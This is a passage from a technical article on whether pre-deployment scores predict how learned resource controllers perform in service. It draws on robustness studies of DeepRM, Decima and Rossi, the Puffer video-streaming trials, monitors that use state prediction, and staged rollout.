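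The tests start from states close to failure, so these percentages are not failure rates in normal play. The controller might never reach some of these states by itself. This matters less to an operator who is replacing a controller, because the new version takes over in whatever state the old one left the system in.

Chance events call for repeated tests. To have a probability c of seeing an outcome that occurs with probability p, an evaluator needs about

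$$n=\frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}$$

repetitions. An outcome with a 10% chance needs 22 repetitions for 90% confidence, while one with a 0.1% chance needs about 2,300. This is a strong reason to start near the danger rather than wait for random runs to reach it.

To get starting states that were varied rather than dangerous, Tappler and colleagues also repeatedly changed, removed or inserted actions in the successful sequence, keeping variants that earned reward and reached new parts of the game. They then handed over to the controller at different points along each variant and compared its reward with what the rest of the variant would have earned. At the earlier handover points, only one of the well-trained controllers did better than the variants, even though the variants came from a few hours of search on a laptop and the controllers had trained for days on a cluster.

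Controllers with higher reward generally failed less often in the safety tests. Across all the controllers and four stages of training, the correlation between average reward and failure rate was −0.7, so differences in reward account for about half of the variation in failures. But among the controllers with little training, the safest one earned the lowest reward.

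## Do these scores predict how a controller will perform in operation?

The Super Mario tests compared reward with failures in the same simulated game. Operators need to know whether a score calculated before deployment predicts how a controller will behave in service, which is harder to establish.

To find out, someone would have to score a group of controllers, record the ranking, run all of them on live systems under comparable conditions and compare the two rankings. They would have to fix the weights before scoring, because different weights can put any of four controllers first in VMware's published figures. They would also need to measure a live outcome that isn't part of the score, such as minutes of outage, and check whether the composite score predicts that outcome better than return alone does. If return does just as well, the robustness and monotonicity scores add nothing to the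 prediction.

The group of controllers tested would have to be fairly large, because two controllers would finish in the predicted order half the time by chance, while five would do so only once in 120 times. The test would also have to include the lowest-ranked controllers. An operator who trusts the score won't want to run them, but can't learn whether they would have done better by deploying only the top-ranked ones.

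Chakravarthy and colleagues didn't do any of this, so the nearest evidence comes from studies that asked related questions.

### Nine predictions about three learned controllers

Khilji and colleagues re-tested three influential learned controllers for computer clusters. The first, DeepRM, is the job scheduler that Kazak and colleagues checked. The second, Decima, schedules jobs made up of many dependent stages. The third, which Khilji and colleagues call Rossi after its lead author, is the autoscaler whose advantage depended heavily on what it was compared with.

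Each controller faced three disturbances: late measurements, a workload with more very large jobs, and an attack that made small changes to the learned controller's inputs to change its action. The first two affected both the learned controller and its comparator, while the attack affected only the learned controller.

This makes nine combinations. For each one, the team predicted that the disturbance would degrade the learned controller's performance more than a conventional comparator's. They **pre-registered** these predictions by writing down the comparator, the size of the disturbance and the statistical test before running any disturbed test. Each comparison used 30 pairs of runs, with both controllers run under the same conditions in each pair.

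The table shows the comparator's result minus the learned controller's, so a positive number means the learned controller did better. The unit is slowdown (how long a job takes relative to its ideal duration) for DeepRM, a cost for Rossi, and average job completion time for Decima.

| System and comparator | No disturbance | Late measurements | Heavier workload | Input attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
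| DeepRM, against a packing rule | +24.5 | +195.7 | +91.8 | +23.6 |
| Rossi, against a threshold rule | −85.8 | +965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |
| Decima, against a fixed division of machines | 3% better | +716,396 | +8,044 | +2,001 |

Seven of the nine predictions failed, but this is weaker evidence for learned control than it appears. The test counted a prediction as confirmed whenever the learned controller did worse than its comparator under the disturbance, so it measured which controller was ahead, not how much performance either had lost. Both confirmed predictions concern Rossi, which was already behind under normal conditions, and the attack widened the gap by only about 5 units.

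The seven failures are also hard to interpret. A learned controller can outscore its comparator under a disturbance because it performs well or because the comparator performs terribly, and the difference between their scores doesn't show which.

### How the comparators failed

Rossi's lead of 965 units came mostly from the very poor performance of the threshold rule in its simulator. With measurements 10 seconds old, the rule kept reacting to conditions that had already passed. It swung between the lowest and highest permitted number of replicas, and the load on the service repeatedly reached about three times its capacity. The rule was competitive when the delay was 2 seconds or less but performed very badly at 5 seconds or more.

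Rossi's lead was only 23 units against the rule equivalent to Kubernetes' current autoscaler. This rule waits five minutes before scaling down, so one outdated low reading doesn't make it remove replicas. Khilji and colleagues then varied the rule's target utilisation from 40% to 70%, with and without the five-minute wait. Rossi's lead was at most 62 units across the eight versions, and it disappeared at every target of 60% or more. Without late measurements, the Kubernetes-style rule at its original settings beat Rossi by 32 units. It also beat Rossi under the heavier workload and the attack.

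DeepRM's lead over the packing rule when measurements arrive late is partly a result of how the experimenters simulated the delay. Their procedure left the packing rule idle in 68.6% of the steps, a handicap that no operator would build into a real scheduler. When they let the rule start the first job that fit instead, DeepRM stayed ahead, but its lead shrank by about 63%.

Decima's results are more robust. It beat the fixed division of machines in all 30 runs with late measurements. It also beat a stronger scheduler, which always picks the job with the least work remaining, in all four conditions. The original Decima paper reported a 21% improvement over tuned rules on a real 25-machine cluster. That figure may well be correct, but nobody can check it from the released code, which contains only a simulator and lacks the strongest of those rules. In that simulator, a newly trained Decima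 beat the best conventional rule included in the code by 3%.

An operator can avoid much of this trouble by comparing the candidate with the controller already in service. That is the controller the candidate will replace, and the operator has a strong reason to configure it properly.

### Verdicts that changed with the test

Khilji and colleagues committed in advance to repeating each test with different sizes of disturbance and reporting any change of winner. In the main test with late measurements, Decima won by 716,000 units. With the delay setting at a quarter of its value in the main test, the fixed division of machines won 24 of the 30 runs, though its lead was only about 13,000 units. An evaluator who had tried only the shorter delay would have preferred the fixed division.

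Rossi's result also depends on whether the controller keeps learning while it runs, as the published version does. When Khilji and colleagues froze it after training, its cost without any disturbance rose from 204 to 609. With late measurements, it went from 965 units better than the threshold rule to 234 units worse. They based their main results on the version that keeps learning because the frozen one didn't reproduce the original paper's figures. VMware's patent application describes live agents that don't learn while in service, so the frozen result is more relevant to an operator with that design.

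Rossi's cost function also hides a large difference in behaviour, because it gives configuration changes a weight of only 0.01, compared with 0.90 for missed service targets and 0.09 for resources. Without disturbances, Rossi made about 1,500 configuration changes in each test window, while the threshold rule made 56. Raising the weight on changes to 0.30 increased the threshold rule's advantage from 99 to 487 units. The threshold rule won with every set of weights the team tried, so in this case the weights affected only the margin. Khilji and colleagues recommend reporting missed targets, configuration changes, overload and the slowest response times separately, so that operators can apply their own weights.

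### Stable actions and stable outcomes

The study's input attack, the part most relevant to VMware's robustness score, changed DeepRM's preferred action in 69.8% of the states tested. If an evaluator counted any change of action as a failure, as VMware did for controllers with a fixed list of actions, DeepRM could score at most about 30% on those states. VMware's controllers all scored above 96%, but the two studies defined the size of a disturbance differently.

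Under the attack, DeepRM's lead over the packing rule, which still saw the true state, fell only from 24.5 to 23.6. The attack also changed Rossi's action in 20.9% of steps and lowered the probability that Decima gave to the attacked action from 0.341 to 0.279, but neither controller's overall result changed much. **Outcome robustness**, or how little the operational result worsens under a disturbance, can therefore be high even when local robustness is low.

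The reverse also happens. When measurements arrived late, the threshold rule's cost rose enormously, but its local robustness score would have been unchanged because the rule still gave the same action for the same reading. The score measures how the action depends on the reading, so it would not reflect the harm caused by acting on old readings.

Khilji and colleagues tested one explanation for DeepRM's resilience to the attack. A scheduler often has several nearly equivalent jobs to choose from, so switching between them may make little difference. If this redundancy protected DeepRM, offering it fewer jobs should make the attack more harmful. They retrained it with only three waiting jobs visible at a time instead of ten, and the attack still did no detectable harm. With only one visible job, the controller never learned to schedule competently, so they couldn't use that version to test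 the explanation.

The redundancy explanation therefore has no support, and nobody knows what protects the outcome. The scheduler may correct its mistakes at the next step, when a job it wrongly passed over is still waiting, but the experiment didn't test this.

The attack also searches for changes that alter the action, and the power-grid tests showed that these aren't necessarily the most damaging changes. DeepRM's resilience is limited too, since the simulation never finished when the attack was four times as large. Average slowdown can also stay the same while a few jobs wait far too long.

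The study by Khilji and colleagues shows that a high local robustness score can't be treated as a measurement of outcomes. The score might still help predict them, since across many controllers, those with steadier actions might have steadier outcomes. The study covered three systems, two of which have an author in common, and every test was a simulation that left out much of what goes wrong on shared machines.

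### Field evidence from video streaming

The best field evidence comes from Puffer, a Stanford website that streams live television and randomly assigns each viewing session to one of several algorithms that choose video quality, and viewers don't know which one they have. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) reports an eight-month trial in 2019 with 637,189 streams.

Five programs took part. Pensieve is the reinforcement-learning controller whose networks later failed several property checks. BBA is a simple rule that picks the picture quality based on how much video has already downloaded. MPC-HM and its more cautious variant, RobustMPC-HM, plan several steps ahead using a conventional forecast of network speed. Fugu uses the same kind of planner, but a neural network predicts how long each piece of video will take to arrive. The table gives the results, with picture quality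 in decibels (higher is better).

| Program | Time stalled | Picture quality (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 |
| MPC-HM | 0.22% | 16.61 |
| BBA | 0.19% | 16.56 |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 |
| RobustMPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 |

Pensieve's developers reported that it beat BBA and both planners in simulation and in small tests on real networks. On Puffer, it stalled slightly less than BBA but had clearly lower picture quality. The comparison is a little unfair to Pensieve because Yan and colleagues couldn't adapt it to the measure of picture quality that the other programs used, so it maximises the amount of data per second instead.

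Yan and colleagues also ran programs in an emulator, which replays recorded network speeds to real software. According to the 2019 preprint of *Learning in situ*, Pensieve stalled least in the emulator and MPC-HM had the best picture quality. In the live trial, RobustMPC-HM stalled least and Fugu had the best picture quality. A version of Fugu trained in the emulator did far worse with real viewers than any of the other programs. The emulator scores predicted live results poorly, and a composite score needs a similar comparison between scores before deployment and results afterwards.

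A later, more encouraging result from Puffer shows that a controller trained entirely in simulation can do very well in service. In *Plume*, Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained Gelato, a reinforcement-learning controller, on network traces recorded on Puffer. On Puffer from October 2022 to October 2023, Gelato stalled 81% less than BBA and 78% less than a version of Fugu trained in February 2019. It also had better picture quality than both.

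Patel and colleagues deployed two versions of Gelato. One trained on randomly chosen traces, and the other spent extra time on rarer kinds, such as those from slow connections. The second version earned more reward in simulation. In service, it stalled 75% less than another program on the site, while the first version stalled 45% less, and the two versions had almost the same picture quality. Simulated reward predicted the live order of these two controllers, but with only two, it would do so by chance half the time. The training traces can't be the whole reason for Gelato's success, because Yan and colleagues had retrained one of the earlier programs on Puffer's traces and found little change.

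Puffer also shows how much data a live comparison needs. Only 4% of the streams in the 2019 trial stalled. Even with at least two and a half years of video for each program, the 95% confidence intervals for time stalled ranged from ±13% to ±21% of the average. A Facebook study of a controller similar to Pensieve covered 30 million streams and found no change in stalling beyond noise.

The width of such an interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so narrowing ±17% to ±1% would take 17² = 289 times as much data, or about 700 years of video per program. A large streaming service could collect that quickly, but Puffer was streaming about 60 days of video a day in early 2020. If VMware's four controllers trained under stable load differed as little in live performance as they did in reward, an operator might never be able to tell which was best. Choosing the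 wrong one would hardly matter, though, unless they differed in rare failures.

Retraining may also achieve less than operators expect. Puffer retrained Fugu's predictor every day and kept the February 2019 version running unchanged. *Learning in situ* found no detectable benefit from the daily retraining. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (2024) reports that over almost three years, the retrained version had 0.17% better picture quality and about 4% less stalling than the unchanged one. Conditions in a data centre may change faster than on Puffer, but the newest controller isn't necessarily better.

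### Watching the controller after deployment

If scores can't reliably predict live performance, the operator has to keep checking the controller after deployment. *Quality Management for AI-Generated Self-Adaptive Resource Controllers* (2025) proposes doing this with a second control loop, which monitors the controller while the controller monitors the system. Monitoring reward may not give enough warning, because reward may fall only after the damage has built up.

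Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, tested a monitor that doesn't use reward. It records each state S, the action A and the next state S′, and measures how well the state and action together predict what comes next:

$$P=\frac{I(S,A;\,S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')}$$

H is entropy, which measures how uncertain a quantity is. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the state and action reduces uncertainty about the next state. P is 0 if the state and action give no information about the next state, and it cannot exceed 0.5. If a sensor becomes noisy or a motor weakens, the relation between action and result changes, and P may change before the reward does.

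Hafez and colleagues trained 21 controllers for a simulated running robot and exposed each to eight disturbances, including noisy sensors, noisy motors, a push and stronger gravity. They calculated the monitor's normal range from 14 undisturbed episodes. The monitor raised an alarm if P or any of three related measures moved more than three standard deviations from its average. It detected 89.3% of the disturbances, while the same alarm rule applied to reward detected 44.0%. The typical delay before detection was about 2,100 steps for the monitor and 9,200 for reward.

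The gap is probably smaller than it looks from these figures, because any of the monitor's four measures can set off an alarm, whereas reward is a single measure. Comparing reward with P alone is fairer, and P still detected clearly more (73.2% against 44.0%).

False alarms are a bigger concern, because Hafez and colleagues didn't run a separate test for them. After each disturbance began, the remaining 36,000 steps held about 120 separate windows of 300 steps. If a measure varies normally and nothing is wrong, the chance that at least one of 120 independent windows falls outside three standard deviations is

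$$1-0.9973^{120}\approx 28\%$$

The chance of a false alarm is higher with four measures. Some of the detections, by reward as well as by the monitor, may therefore have been alarms that would have gone off anyway. An operator should first run any such monitor for a few normal weeks and count the alarms.

An alarm from this monitor also shows only that the interaction has changed, and DeepRM showed that large changes in behaviour can leave the outcome almost unchanged. Engineers who receive many harmless alarms will start to ignore them. They could sensibly use an alarm as a prompt to check service targets and costs, and reserve automatic rollback for changes in those.

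### Staged rollout

The remaining check is to put the candidate into service gradually. An operator can begin by giving it live measurements and recording its actions without carrying them out. This safely tests the candidate under real conditions and quickly reveals absurd decisions, such as removing replicas during an outage. It can't show what effects the candidate's actions would have had, because the old controller is still running the system.

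The next stage is to let the candidate control a small share of the clusters, chosen at random as Puffer chooses sessions. Otherwise, engineers would tend to start with quiet, unimportant clusters, where almost any controller does well. The clusters should not share machines. If they do, a candidate that takes too much capacity will slow down the services under the old controller and look better by comparison. The operator should decide beforehand which results would end the trial, and keep the old controller ready to take over.

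A small trial finds common faults much more reliably than rare ones. Suppose the candidate runs 20 clusters for two weeks without an outage. That is 280 cluster-days, and if outages are independent, the 95% upper limit on their rate is about

$$\frac{3}{280}\approx 1.1\%\ \text{per cluster per day}$$

At that rate, 1,000 clusters would have about 11 outages a day. The trial also provides little evidence about events that didn't occur during those two weeks, such as a tripling of load, so it doesn't replace simulated stress tests or a search for counterexamples.

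Researchers could experiment freely on Puffer because a bad decision only interrupts a viewer's video. A power grid operator has much less room to experiment, so it depends more heavily on simulation and proof.

Staged rollouts could eventually provide the missing validation of composite scores. An operator who retrains regularly could record, before each rollout, which controller has the higher return and which has the higher composite score. The useful cases are those where the two rankings differ and the live trial produces a clear winner. If the composite score were no better than chance, it would rank the winner higher in 32 or more of 50 such cases only about 3% of the time. Collecting 50 cases could take years, since many retrained controllers will differ too little for a live trial to separate them.
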